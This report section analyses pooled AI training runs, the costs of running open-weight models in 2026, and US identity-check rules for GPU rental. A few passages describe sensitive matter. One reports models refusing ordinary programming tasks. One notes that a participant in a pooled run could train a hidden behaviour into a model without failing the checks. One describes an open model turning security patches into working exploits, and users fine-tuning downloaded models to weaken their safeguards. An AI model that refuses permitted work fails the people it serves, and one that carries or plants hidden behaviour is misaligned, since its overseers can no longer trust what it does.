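### Splitting the model between machines

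DiLoCo requires each participant to hold the whole model. At 16 bytes per parameter, training a 10-billion-parameter model takes 160 GB of memory, as much as five RTX 5090s have together. Covenant-72B takes about 1.15 TB, most of the memory in a server with eight B200s. Home graphics cards can join a run of this kind only if each one holds part of the model.

Pluralis Research, a company working on pooled training, showed how to do this in May and June 2026. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trained Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters. The company split the model's 32 layers into seven stages and put several copies of each stage on different machines. Text passes through the stages in order, and corrections pass back through them in reverse.

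Machines now also have to exchange the output of each stage. For a passage of 4,096 tokens, with 5,120 numbers per token, this output is 671 megabits, which takes more than three seconds to send at 200 Mbit/s. The team designed the layers so that about 51 numbers are enough to describe each token's output. The next machine can rebuild the full output exactly, but the restriction reduces the model's adjustable parameters from about 12 billion to 8.6 billion.

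Copies of the same stage also have to stay similar. Every 20 steps, they average 5% of their parameters while training continues, so each parameter is averaged once every 400 steps.

This approach should work better for larger models. Doubling the width of the layers doubles the traffic between stages but quadruples the computation within each stage, so machines spend a smaller share of their time waiting for data.

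Pluralis-8B's final loss was only slightly above that of a reference run on a dedicated cluster. The reference run used the same restricted layers and partial averaging, so the comparison measures the effect of unreliable machines and slow links, but not of the compression. The reference run also stopped after 27,000 of the 60,000 steps. Per unit of peak computing power, Pluralis-8B's run processed text at 63% of the speed of a conventional H100 cluster.

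### The main runs

The FLOP figures in the table come from the training rule, except the one for Pluralis-8B, which Avraham and colleagues measured. The last column gives the cost of the same number of FLOP on H100s at the October 2026 price of $2.74 an hour and 40% utilisation.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Machines at one time | Cost of the same FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6.0 × 10²² | up to 14 servers with 112 H100s | $115,000 |
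| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | no figure | $550,000 |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | up to 20 participants, with at least eight B200s each | $910,000 |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10²² | 44 company machines and about 60 from contributors | $59,000 |

Volunteers had trained much smaller models before. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) mentions a group that used consumer hardware to finish a job in 22 days, when eight V100s would have taken more than three months.

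The company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 using DiLoCo. The servers ran 100 local steps, which took about 38 minutes, and then spent about eight minutes exchanging updates. Prime Intellect chose the participants, and Nous Research did the same when it trained Consilience on its Psyche network.

Neither model did well in tests by Lidin and colleagues. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7% on MMLU, and Consilience scored 24.2%, about the same as guessing. Puro-2B scored 57.4% with roughly a quarter of INTELLECT-1's computation, but its developers used their own testing method and had better training text to choose from. These results don't prove that pooling caused the weak scores.

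INTELLECT-2 pooled more than 800 machines for reinforcement learning instead of pretraining, starting from an existing model with 32 billion parameters. Most machines in such a run only generate attempts at tasks, and they can use a copy of the model that is a few steps out of date. They don't have to exchange gradients, so slow links matter less. In INTELLECT-2, the machines generating attempts did four times as much computation as those updating the model. Prime Intellect went back to a single cluster for INTELLECT-3, a larger project.

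Covenant-72B was trained on Covenant AI's Templar network, which was open to anyone with suitable hardware. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run. A server with eight B200s can draw about 14 kilowatts, so these were data-centre machines, whether the participants owned or rented them. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023, but Llama 2 did better on five of the seven tests. Llama 2 used nearly twice as much computation. Covenant AI did the later fine-tuning without the pool.

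0G Labs, a blockchain company, disputes Covenant's claim to the record. In a press release, 0G Labs (2026) said it had trained a 107-billion-parameter model with China Mobile in July 2025. But the number of parameters doesn't show how much training a model received, and the company didn't say how many tokens it used. It also announced it was retraining the model, this time in public.

### Home cards in Pluralis-8B

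Pluralis-8B comes closest to ordinary people pooling their computers. Pluralis admitted only gaming and workstation cards and one smaller data-centre card, the L40S. RTX 4090s and 5090s made up 55% of the 330 machines contributors brought.

Many contributors appear to have used rented or institutional servers rather than home computers. Half of the machines had at least 504 GB of main memory, while a well-equipped gaming PC has perhaps 64 GB. The median download speed was 703 Mbit/s, and 22% of the machines had L40S cards. The entry requirements excluded most ordinary PCs, since a machine needed 80 GB of main memory and a graphics card with 24 GB.

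Pluralis also supplied much of the computing power. Only its machines ran the first and last stages, which accounted for 30% of the total, and it had another four machines in each middle stage. If those used the same cards as its other machines, the company provided about 56% of the pool. The model is unfinished, since training stopped after 60,000 of a planned 154,900 steps.

### Slow, faulty and dishonest participants

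A slow participant in a DiLoCo run can miss a round, but in a split model it can hold up everyone else, because all the text has to pass through every stage. Pluralis dealt with this by putting more machines in the middle stages than those stages needed. GPUs there were busy 42–50% of the time, compared with 81–87% in the stages that Pluralis ran alone. Contributors with the slowest response times processed about 40% fewer batches than those with the fastest, although they also tended to have weaker cards.

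People often left and rejoined. Avraham and colleagues counted 669 arrivals and 607 departures in 40 days. When many contributors left at once around step 40,000, the loss rose, then recovered within a few thousand steps. The software removed any machine that failed to complete two out of three rounds of averaging.

A stranger can also send useless or harmful updates. Covenant's network checked whether each update reduced the model's error on small samples of text. It gave a negative score to any update that helped more on random text than on the text assigned to that participant, since the sender had probably copied someone else's work. The software also scaled down unusually large updates so that no single participant could dominate the average. An average of 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round, and the network used updates from 16.9 of them. Some of the rest failed the checks,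 but Covenant AI also kept spare participants on purpose.

Checks like these catch idle or copied work more easily than a careful attack, because someone who trains a hidden behaviour into the model can still reduce its error on ordinary text. Pluralis instead checked that contributors ran unmodified software, gave them credentials that it could decline to renew, and let only its own machines do the averaging. Anyone could apply, but the company controlled admission and the most sensitive parts of the run.

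Planning a training run is also harder when the number of machines is unpredictable. Covenant AI had to extend its learning-rate schedule midway through training because fewer participants joined than expected.

### Paying the participants

Participants in Covenant-72B earned rewards through Bittensor, a blockchain that pays for computing work in its own cryptocurrency. These rewards have to compete with what owners could earn by renting out their GPUs. At late-2026 prices of $6.50 to $9.50 per GPU per hour, an owner could rent out eight B200s for $52–76 an hour.

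The whole run took about 260,000 B200-hours, counting only the updates that the network used. This estimate is based on the reported 20-minute rounds, in which each participant processed 11.8 million tokens. Those hours would cost $1.7–2.5 million at late-2026 rental prices, or about $600,000 at the early March price. These cost estimates exclude what participants spent on updates that the network rejected.

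Pluralis hopes to pay contributors from the model's future earnings. Each participant holds only one stage of the model, so nobody can take a complete copy, and the group could in principle charge for access. How much such a model would earn is unknown.

Using volunteers' computers is cheaper for the organiser because the volunteers pay for the electricity. Running a PC with an RTX 5090 for 40 days costs about $125 in electricity at US household rates, which an enthusiast might well be willing to pay.

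### How large pooled runs could grow

Epoch AI found that the computation in the largest pooled runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If both trends continued, pooled runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI considers pooled runs at frontier scale technically feasible, because developers have not yet combined all the available ways to save bandwidth, but it doubts that pooled projects can gather enough hardware this decade.

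Epoch AI estimates that the largest pooled networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000, based on comparisons with two older networks. At its peak, folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Running at that speed for 100 days would give 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, over 40 times as much as Covenant-72B's training used. The Bitcoin network contains about $30 billion of equipment, and the same sum spent on AI chips would pay for a training run of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

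Both comparisons are generous because training is harder to divide than the work of Folding@home or Bitcoin, which splits into separate jobs that a million computers can do without exchanging much data. Covenant-72B used at most 20 participants at once, and Pluralis-8B admitted about 60 contributors. Attempts to join Pluralis-8B came from 612 internet addresses, of which 404 were never admitted, mostly because the run was full. Running more copies of each stage could have let the copies drift further apart and slowed the model's progress. Larger models can use more machines, but a lack of willing participants was not the main limit on these two runs.

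Growth has also slowed since the period Epoch AI measured. The largest pooled run grew eightfold in the roughly 15 months between INTELLECT-1 in late 2024 and Covenant-72B in March 2026. That is about fivefold a year, no faster than Epoch AI's figure for frontier training. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, but the newest of the four, Pluralis-8B, was also the smallest.

Growth probably started from a lower speed than Epoch AI's article suggests. The article puts Covenant's network at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, about 300 times less than a frontier data centre, but the batch sizes and round times that Lidin and colleagues report imply about 8.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for 20 participants. Epoch AI's lower estimate of 30-fold growth fits this smaller figure, since folding@home's peak was 29 times as high. If the smaller figure is right, a frontier data centre was about 3,500 times as fast as the network.

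### Pooling compared with renting

Covenant-72B, the largest pooled run, used slightly less computation than $1 million buys at the October 2026 price of an H100. Ten million dollars would buy about 11 times as much as that run used. The total computation from all of Pluralis-8B's contributors falls within the $100,000 tier.

A group with enough money would therefore do better to rent a single cluster, if it can find one, because it would avoid the loss of efficiency, the need to rely on strangers and most of the special software. Pooling makes more sense for people who already own hardware, can get donated computing time, or cannot find enough GPUs in one place during a shortage.

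A group of hobbyists could probably pool only a modest amount of computation. If a hundred people each ran an RTX 5090 for 40 days at 20% utilisation, about the level in the middle stages of Pluralis-8B, they would produce 1.4 × 10²² FLOP and together pay about $12,500 for electricity. Luo and colleagues did slightly more computation for Puro-2B in less than 18 days, with at most 96 of the same cards in one place.

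## Running open-weight models on a small budget

People with small budgets can run models that they could never afford to train. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI used 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its model Kimi K2.5, slightly more compute than $10 million buys at the October 2026 price of an H100. Moonshot AI then published the parameters, so anyone can run the model for the cost of the hardware. The main constraint is memory. Its size determines which models a machine can hold, and its bandwidth largely determines how fast they run.

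### Memory for the parameters

The memory a model needs follows from its size:

gigabytes = billions of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with 32 billion parameters takes up 64 GB at 16 bits per parameter, 32 GB at 8 bits and 16 GB at 4 bits. The table applies the same calculation to some of the largest open-weight models of 2026. For each model, it also gives the cheapest recent data-centre GPUs that can hold it and their total hourly rent. The prices come from overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices*, which collected offers from Runpod and Vast.ai on 14 November 2026. AMD's MI300X has 192 GB of memory, and its MI350X has about 290 GB.

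| Model | Parameters | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 5.6 TB: 24 MI350X, $132 | 2.8 TB: 16 MI350X, $88 | 1.4 TB: 8 MI350X, $44 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 3.2 TB: 16 MI350X, $88 | 1.6 TB: 8 MI350X, $44 | 0.8 TB: 8 MI300X, $19 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 1 trillion | 2 TB: 8 MI350X, $44 | 1 TB: 8 MI300X, $19 | 0.5 TB: 4 MI300X, $10 |
| GLM-5 | 744 billion | 1.5 TB: 8 MI350X, $44 | 0.74 TB: 8 MI300X, $19 | 0.37 TB: 4 MI300X, $10 |
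| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 billion | 0.57 TB: 4 MI300X, $10 | 0.28 TB: 2 MI300X, $5 | 0.14 TB: 1 MI300X, $2.39 |

Three of these models have newer versions (GLM-5.3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and MiMo-V2.6-Pro), whose sizes may differ. Software for new models tends to work on NVIDIA chips first. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists one compatible Dell server, with NVIDIA B300s, for the model of that name, which is the same size as K3.1 Pro. Renting eight B300s costs $56 an hour at the cheapest listing and $85 at the typical price.

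Smaller models fit on machines that people can keep at home. Two linked DGX Sparks, with 256 GB of memory between them, can hold DeepSeek V4 Flash at 4 bits, and a Mac Studio with 512 GB can hold GLM-5.

Real files are larger than the rule suggests. A common 4-bit format, MXFP4, stores an extra 8-bit scale for every 32 numbers, which brings the average to 4.25 bits per number. Developers also keep the most sensitive parts of a model at higher precision. Kimi K2.6, with a trillion parameters, takes up about 630 GB at 4 bits instead of the expected 500 GB. Hobbyists have reduced it to 340 GB by storing most parameters in 2 bits.

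In Kimi K3, a mixture-of-experts model, only the sub-networks called "routed experts" are stored at 4 bits per parameter. The layer sizes in SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* imply that these experts hold about 2.72 trillion parameters, which take up 1.45 TB. The remaining parameters, roughly 55 billion, are stored at 16 bits and add 0.11 TB, for a total of 1.56 TB. A server with eight B200s has slightly less memory than that. Users in the online discussion *Deploy guide & hardware requirements for Kimi-K3* disagreed about whether the published weights are in 4 or 16 bits, but one user's estimate of 21 H100s (1.68 TB of memory) is close to this total.

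The loss in quality at 4 bits is usually small. *Kimi K2.6 MXFP4* reports that converting K2.6 from one 4-bit format to another by simple rounding lowered its MMLU score from 89.62% to 89.05%. But a multiple-choice exam may not detect damage that builds up over long tasks. Moonshot AI reduced this risk in K3 by simulating 4-bit rounding throughout post-training, so that the model adapted to it.

### Working memory for long inputs

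A model also needs memory for the text it is working on. For each token it has read, the attention layers store numbers that later tokens refer back to, known as the key-value cache. In the original design of attention, a model with K3's 93 layers, 96 attention heads per layer and 128 numbers per head would store

93 × 96 × 128 × 2 ≈ 2.3 million numbers per token

The factor of two accounts for the key and the value that each head stores. At 16 bits, this comes to 4.6 megabytes per token, so K3's maximum input of about a million tokens would need 4.8 TB of memory, three times as much as the parameters need.

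K3 needs far less memory because only 24 of its layers store data for every token, compressed to 576 numbers per layer. That takes 27,648 bytes per token, or 29 GB for a full million-token input. The other 69 layers store a fixed-size summary that takes about 0.2 GB per conversation. K3.1 Pro replaces some of the 24 layers with a sparser kind, so its figures may differ slightly.

Small models can need more working memory than this because many use an older design. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a popular 30-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, stores about 98 kilobytes per token. At 4 bits, its parameters take up about 16 GB of an RTX 5090's 32 GB, which leaves room for roughly 130,000 tokens, or four conversations of 32,000 tokens each.

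### Speed for one user

Reading the active parameters from memory for every token sets an upper limit on speed:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

A dense model with 32 billion parameters takes up 17 GB at 4.25 bits per parameter. An RTX 5090 reads 1,792 GB per second from memory, so it can generate at most 105 tokens per second with this model. The DGX Spark reads 273 GB per second, so it can generate at most 16.

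Measured speeds follow the same pattern. In October 2025 the research group LMSYS tested OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, which activates about 3.6 billion parameters per token. It generated 205 tokens a second on the RTX 5090 and 49.7 on the Spark. The difference in speed was proportionally smaller than the difference in bandwidth, probably because fixed delays take up more of the time when a model is small and the memory is fast.

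Kimi K3 is much more demanding. About 49 billion of its 104 billion active parameters are in 4-bit experts and the rest are at 16 bits, so each token requires reading about 137 GB. Eight B300s, with a combined memory bandwidth of about 64 TB per second, could in principle generate 470 tokens a second for one user. The real speed is much lower because the GPUs exchange results in every layer. Someone could also spread K3 over 16 DGX Sparks, as the same online discussion suggests. If the machines worked one after another, each on its own layers, the cluster could not exceed two tokens a second. Splitting every layer across all 16 raises the limit but requires constant communication over slow links.

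### Serving many requests at once

The cost per token falls when many conversations share each reading of the parameters, but mixture-of-experts models save less because different tokens use different experts. K3 uses 16 of 896 experts in each layer for each token. With 200 conversations at once, a step uses about 97% of the experts on average, if the choices are evenly spread. The server then reads about 1.52 TB of parameters to write 200 tokens, or 7.6 GB per token, which is one-eighteenth of the amount for a single user.

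A server generates more tokens in total when many users share it. DeepSeek reported in early 2025 that each of its servers with eight H800s generated about 14,800 tokens a second, while each user received 20 to 22. In May 2025, LMSYS ran DeepSeek's model on a rented cluster with inputs of 2,000 tokens and measured about 22,300 tokens a second per server with eight H100s. At the October 2026 H100 price, a million output tokens would cost $0.41 at DeepSeek's speed and $0.27 at LMSYS's, not counting the separate servers that process the input.

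A customer with one rented server would get less, because both groups spread the model over a dozen or more servers. Each GPU then held only a few experts and used them for many requests. SemiAnalysis reports that Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 closely linked GPUs for K3.

### How many agents each budget can run

In an agent, a model works on a task by itself, using tools such as a command line and reading the results before it continues. The estimates below assume an agent that runs continuously and generates a million tokens a day, or about 12 per second. Its context averages 100,000 tokens. Each call to the model adds 2,000 new input tokens and returns 1,000 output tokens.

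Such an agent needs about 3 GB of working memory with Kimi K3. A server with eight B300s has about 2.3 TB, of which the parameters use 1.56 TB. After a margin for the serving software, about 0.6 TB remains, enough for 200 agents, which together need 2,300 tokens a second. To generate one token for each agent, the server would read about 2.1 TB of parameters and working memory. This takes 33 milliseconds, which limits the server to about 6,000 tokens a second. The agents need about 40% of that limit, which real software might well reach, but no measurement confirms this for K3. If the software stores copies of the same working memory on several GPUs, as some setups do, the number of agents could be far lower.

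At the typical price of $10.63 an hour per B300, the server costs about $61,000 for 30 days, or $10 per million tokens generated. The table compares this with buying tokens from a developer.

| Budget | Tokens written on rented B300s | Agents for 30 days on rented B300s | Agents through Moonshot AI | Agents using Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 490 million | none (200 agents for 59 hours) | 5 | 2 |
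| $100,000 | 9.8 billion | 330 | 98 | 44 |
| $1 million | 98 billion | 3,300 | 980 | 440 |
| $10 million | 980 billion | 33,000 | 9,800 | 4,400 |

Anthropic reported running roughly 30,000 agents at once on one internal platform in 2026. By this estimate, a buyer with $10 million could run as many for a month, using a weaker model. But that would take 150 servers with 1,200 B300s in total, which would require a negotiated contract, and overfeed.news based its typical price on a single marketplace offer. Anthropic can also keep its agents running month after month, and its count covers only one platform. The two counts may also represent different amounts of work, since an agent waiting for a person or a program costs very little.

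With $5,000, a smaller model is more practical. That is enough to rent ten RTX 5090s for a month at the typical November price of $0.67 an hour per GPU. Each GPU can run four Qwen3-30B-A3B agents, for a total of 40, but these agents have shorter memories and make many more mistakes.

### Renting servers or paying per token

Developers usually charge separately for tokens the model reads and tokens it writes, with a large discount on text it has already processed. The discount matters for agents because every call resends the whole conversation. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. If repeated text costs a tenth of the reading price, as it did for K3, the agent described above costs $34 a day. A full server does the same work for about $10 a day per agent, but renting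 a server is cheaper only if it runs at least 60 agents around the clock.

Open-weight models are no longer clearly cheaper than every closed one. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol at the same $2 and $10 as Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen at $1.50 and $7.50. Anthropic's top model, Claude Fable 5.2, costs $8 and $40, or about $76 a day for the same agent. The open-weight GLM-5.3 is cheaper than all of these at $1.40 and $4.40, according to the price list IT之家 published on 23 November.

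How much capability a buyer gives up by choosing an open-weight model depends on the task. The Chinese technology site IT之家 relays a table of scores in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. The open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks, close to Claude Opus 5.5 (66.4%) and ahead of GPT-6 Astra (58.2%). On a version with scientific tasks, it scored 38.1%, compared with 63.3% for Opus 5.5 and 68.1% for Astra. Moonshot AI, which develops Kimi, has an interest in choosing favourable tests. In Agent Arena, which ranks models using more than 17,500 sessions with real users, K3.1 Pro came first among open-weight models but 13th overall.

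A developer that sells tokens can see what customers ask for, refuse requests and close accounts. When Moonshot AI gave several models 80 programming tasks, some related to security, GPT-5.6 Sol refused ten. Claude Fable 5 refused one, and its safeguards triggered a fallback in 13 others. Developers also restrict who can use some models. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.2, which has fewer safeguards than Fable 5.2, only to verified organisations and some business customers. OpenAI limits GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

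Once someone has downloaded a model, its developer can no longer monitor how they use it or take it back. This protects confidential data and keeps the model available to projects that depend on it, but it also removes a check on misuse. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment from October 2026 in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. The model produced attacks on six releases at roughly $1,000 each, well within the smallest budget tier.

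Developers can still limit a model before they release it. Moonshot AI removed cybersecurity data from K3.1 Pro's training, and the published version solved 81% of the problems in an internal security test, compared with 90.5% for the unrestricted one. The reduction was small, and users can fine-tune a downloaded model to recover lost skills or make it refuse less.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

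In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap was 8 points on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In October 2025 it had estimated a gap of three months and about 7 points. The change is small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 in April 2026, with a range of 148.4 to 159.3. The first closed model with a higher score, Gemini 3 Pro, had come out five months earlier.

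The newest estimate is similar. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on an index by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. K3.1 Pro had been 64 days behind when its parameters came out on 4 November, and the lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. At release, DeepSeek-R1 had been 130 days behind and Kimi K3 95, so the lag has no clear trend.

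Open-weight models are further behind on other tests. In September 2026, Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months in understanding photos of furniture assembly, and in October it found a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of about 4.4 months in the length of tasks that models can complete.

Public benchmarks may overstate the ability of open-weight models, since developers can train for tests they have seen. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public and private benchmarks and suggests that the public ones understate the lag of open-weight models by almost a factor of two. On that basis, the true lag in general ability would be closer to six or eight months. However, private testers often run open-weight models through third-party hosts, whose versions can perform worse than the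 originals, so private results may overstate the lag.

All these estimates compare the strongest models regardless of size. K3.1 Pro may be only three months behind, but a person needs a server costing at least $44 an hour to run a private copy.

### Models that fit on one gaming card

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best models that fit on one RTX 5090 matched the best models overall from six to twelve months earlier. According to a summary on the Longterm Wiki, the lag was six months on Artificial Analysis' index, seven months on the GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro exams, and twelve months on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. For example, Alibaba's updated Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2025, six months after OpenAI's o3-mini scored 55.

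The twelve-month lag on LMArena may be the most realistic estimate. Epoch AI warns that small models are more likely to be tuned for particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be longer than the lag measured on exams.

Epoch AI has apparently not repeated the measurement, but a more recent forecast suggests a longer lag. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman predicted that a model as capable as GLM-5.2 would fit on one RTX 5090 by late 2027, and called this conservative. GLM-5.2 came out in mid-2026 and was probably several months behind the best closed models. If he is right, the card will run a model that capable about a year and a half after GLM-5.2 came out, and closer to two years after the best closed models reached that level. The card also costs far more now than the $2,500 or less that Epoch AI assumed.

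### The price of a fixed score and the price of the best score

The price of reaching a given level of ability has fallen quickly. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, calculated what it cost to run models through three benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the tokens each model used by the cheapest price on offer at the time, so a model that charges little per token but thinks at length doesn't look artificially cheap. Then they fitted the equation

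log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × performance + β₂ × time

where β₂ gives the yearly price change at a fixed level of performance. For models that no earlier one had beaten on both score and price, the cost fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and 11.7 on a mathematics test.

These factors are imprecise. The 90% confidence intervals run from 2.4 to 11.5 for the science questions and from 5.3 to 25.9 for mathematics. For software repair, the central estimate is 4.7, but the interval is wide enough that prices may have risen. The factors also apply only to someone who always picks the best offer. Across all open-weight models, the price of a fixed score on the science questions fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change.

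For the best-value open-weight models, the price fell by a factor of about 4.6 or 4.7 a year on the science questions and the mathematics test. After removing the effect of better hardware, Gundlach and colleagues attribute a factor of about three to improved methods. The price of a fixed score fell 31-fold a year among models with the highest science scores, but only 1.7-fold among the weakest. Waiting a year therefore saves much more for a buyer who wants the latest abilities than for one who needs only a basic chatbot.

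Meanwhile, the cost of running the record-holding model through a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because newer models are larger and write much more before answering. This range is based on only five to seven record-holders per benchmark. On the science questions, about half of the progress among the best-value models disappeared when Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of running the test constant. Higher spending explained less of the progress on the other two tests.

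The study's data end before GPU rents rose in 2026. Higher rents should have slowed the fall in prices or partly reversed it, but Moonshot AI charged a third less for K3.1 Pro in October than it had for K3 in July, even though K3.1 Pro is a better model with the same number of parameters. Renting servers to run the same models became more expensive over those months.

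## Identity checks on people who rent computing power

The developer of an open-weight model cannot monitor people who have downloaded it. If they run it on rented GPUs, the rental company may be the only AI business that deals with them directly. Few governments require that company to identify its customers. The main US proposal for a general rule dates from January 2024 and apparently never took effect.

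### What providers must know and what they ask

US law doesn't require companies that rent out GPUs to verify every customer's identity. It does forbid them to serve people and organisations under US sanctions, so a careful provider checks customers' names against the government's lists. In May 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which handles export controls, warned that providers may need a licence if they know that a customer from China or certain other countries will train a model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Outside such cases, BIS does not treat cloud computing as an export, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026).

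Providers vary in what they ask customers for. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposed rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, summarises what companies told the bureau. They said they had no standard set of questions but normally required an email address and a payment method. A payment card ties the account to someone whose bank has checked them, but the provider itself may know little more than a name.

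Larger orders usually involve more checks, mostly for commercial reasons. To protect themselves against stolen cards and unpaid bills, the biggest cloud companies limit how many data-centre GPUs a new account can start, and customers have to ask for more. Before signing a contract for hundreds of GPUs, a provider will also want to know whether the customer can pay. Someone spending $5,000 may remain almost anonymous to the provider, while someone spending $1 million on a contract probably won't.

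### The rule proposed in January 2024

Two presidential orders led to the proposal. Donald Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term. It targeted foreign hackers who rented American servers, attacked from them and moved to new ones before investigators could catch up. Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 added concerns about AI, including that such hackers might train large models to aid their attacks.

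The rule would apply to "infrastructure as a service", meaning rented processing, storage or networking on which customers run software they choose. It would cover a share of one machine, a whole cluster and free trials, with no minimum spending.

Each provider would have to run a customer identification programme that collects every customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, means and source of payment, and the IP addresses from which they use the account. The provider would use this information to work out which customers are foreign, and would have to verify only those customers' identities. If the customer is an organisation, the check would also cover its beneficial owners, the people who exercise substantial control over it or own at least 25% of it.

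Students in Ohio and Toronto who each rent one H100 would thus fill in the same form, but only the student in Toronto would also have to prove her identity. If she owned 30% of an American start-up, the company renting computing power to the start-up would have to verify her identity too.

Providers could choose how to verify customers, with or without documents, as long as they formed a "reasonable belief" about who each customer was. BIS decided against requiring national identification numbers because it considered verifying them too burdensome. Each provider would need a procedure for customers it could not verify, such as refusing the account or monitoring it more closely, and a way for legitimate customers to challenge a failed check. It would have to keep the records for two years after the account was closed or last used. Each year it would also have to certify to the government that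 its programme was up to date and report how often verification had failed.

American resellers would have the same duties as the companies whose capacity they sell. Foreign resellers would need an equivalent programme. If a US provider received evidence that a foreign reseller had no working programme, it would have to end the relationship within 30 days.

A separate part of the rule would require providers to report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The report would include the customer's details and the existence of the training run. BIS left the technical definition of such models to later notices. The law firm Morrison Foerster warned in its summary, *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, that the definition could cover all sufficiently large models, whatever their purpose.

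Executive Order 14110 set a provisional threshold for these reports of more than 10²⁶ FLOP on a cluster in one data centre with a peak speed of at least 10²⁰ FLOP/s (about 100,000 H100s). At the October 2026 rental price, $10 million buys about a nineteenth of the required FLOP, so the reports would not have covered any of the four budgets considered here. The identity checks would have covered foreign customers at all four.

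The rule would also have let the Secretary of Commerce restrict or prohibit accounts for particular foreigners, or for customers from a country that many attackers operated from. Providers that broke the rule would have faced civil or criminal penalties. Providers with a good enough programme against abuse could have applied for an exemption from the identity checks.

### The status of the proposal

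The Department of Commerce (2024) accepted comments until 29 April 2024. BIS had not issued a final version when Trump returned to office and revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. That order was the basis for the AI training reports and for the explicit duty to make foreign resellers check their customers.

The identity checks still have a legal basis because Executive Order 13984 remains in force. A March 2026 notice in the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal, extends the national emergency over foreign cyberattacks and lists that order among the measures taken under it. BIS could therefore still issue the part about identifying foreign customers.

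The Department of Commerce doesn't appear to have finalized its proposed rule on identity checks for cloud customers by December 2026. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, describes the rule as proposed but not enacted. The entry relies on a copy from March 2025, so it is weak evidence about the end of 2026, but there is no sign of a later final rule.

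Another withdrawn rule is easy to confuse with this one. On 26 February 2026 BIS sent the White House a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation", then withdrew it about two weeks later. The blog Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) links the rule to a plan to replace parts of a January 2025 regulation on the spread of AI technology abroad. PYMNTS's *US Pulls Back Draft Regulation Targeting Global AI Chip Shipments* (2026), which apparently describes the same withdrawal, reports that the draft would have required government approval for chip exports worldwide. Because the rule concerned chip shipments, its withdrawal did not change the status of the 2024 proposal.

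### Export licences and bills in Congress

Customer checks entered binding US rules in January 2026 through export licences. BIS had previously refused licences to export chips like the H200 to China by default. Under a rule of 15 January (Federal Register, 2026), it now reviews applications case by case when the exporter meets a list of conditions.

The rule covers chips whose speed in TFLOP/s, multiplied by the number of bits in each value, is below 21,000. The H200, with 989 TFLOP/s at 16 bits, comes to about 15,800. The B200 comes to about 36,000, so it doesn't qualify. The rule also sets a limit on memory bandwidth.

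Several of the conditions concern the people who will use the chips. The exporter must:

- describe the buyer's KYC procedures for keeping out banned users, such as military ones
- list the remote users whom the buyer intends to serve in China, Macau, Russia, Iran and four other countries, or who belong to companies based there
- confirm, if the buyer rents out the chips, that it will not pass models trained on them to users missing from the application unless BIS agrees.

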